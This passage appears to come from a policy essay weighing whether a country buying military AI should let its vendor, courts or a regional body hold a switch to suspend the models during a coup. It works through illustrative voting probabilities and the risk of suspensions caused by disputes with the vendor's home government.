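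One reply is that open limits differ from sabotage. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. That argument is a good defence of the vendor's honesty, and a buyer who knows the limits can choose another supplier. But openness does not help a government that accepted the limits in peacetime and finds in a crisis that the vendor interprets them differently than it does.

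Fixing the conditions in advance would leave less room for such disputes. The contract could allow suspension only if, for example, the constitutional court and the speaker of parliament both sent a verified request, so the vendor would not have to judge who governs the country. Plotters could block the request by arresting the speaker first, and a president who controlled the court could carry out a self-coup without triggering a suspension. A written condition also works only if someone is willing to apply it, as with the American ban on aid after coups.

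Another possibility is to share control of the switch. Suppose that the vendor, the country's highest court and a regional organisation each have a vote. Each would vote for suspension in 70% of real coups and, by mistake or under pressure, in 10% of false alarms. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Suspended in a real coup | Suspended in a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
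| One holder acting alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the three votes is better in both respects than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three almost eliminates mistakes, but makes suspension too unlikely to deter the plotters in the example, who hold back only if the chance of suspension is above 37.5%. The numbers are invented, and real holders would influence one another. A regional organisation might also need days to call a meeting.

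These arrangements are all vulnerable because the vendor's home government has not signed the contract. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its models regardless of what it had promised its customers. If a foreign company runs the models on computers in its own country, its government can probably order it to stop, however a court and a regional organisation elsewhere vote.

A suspension unrelated to a coup may also be more likely than a coup. Suppose that plotters would use the force in 2% of years and that the switch would stop them 70% of the time. The switch would then defeat about 1.4 coups per century. If a quarrel with the vendor's government had a 5% chance of causing a suspension each year, the country would lose the use of its force about five times per century. One coup may do more harm than several brief suspensions, and a known switch would also deter some attempts. But a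 government at war could lose a city during a 19-day suspension.

For most buyers, a switch that a foreign vendor controls alone therefore looks like a poor choice, except perhaps for a government that faces a high risk of a coup, has no strong foreign enemy and trusts the vendor's home state. A country that wants protection from both its generals and its supplier could store the weights at home and divide the keys among its own court, parliament and defence ministry. Foreigners could then not stop the force overnight, but they also could not help if plotters captured enough of the key-holders. Outside pressure, like an aid cut, would again take effect only after the coup was over.
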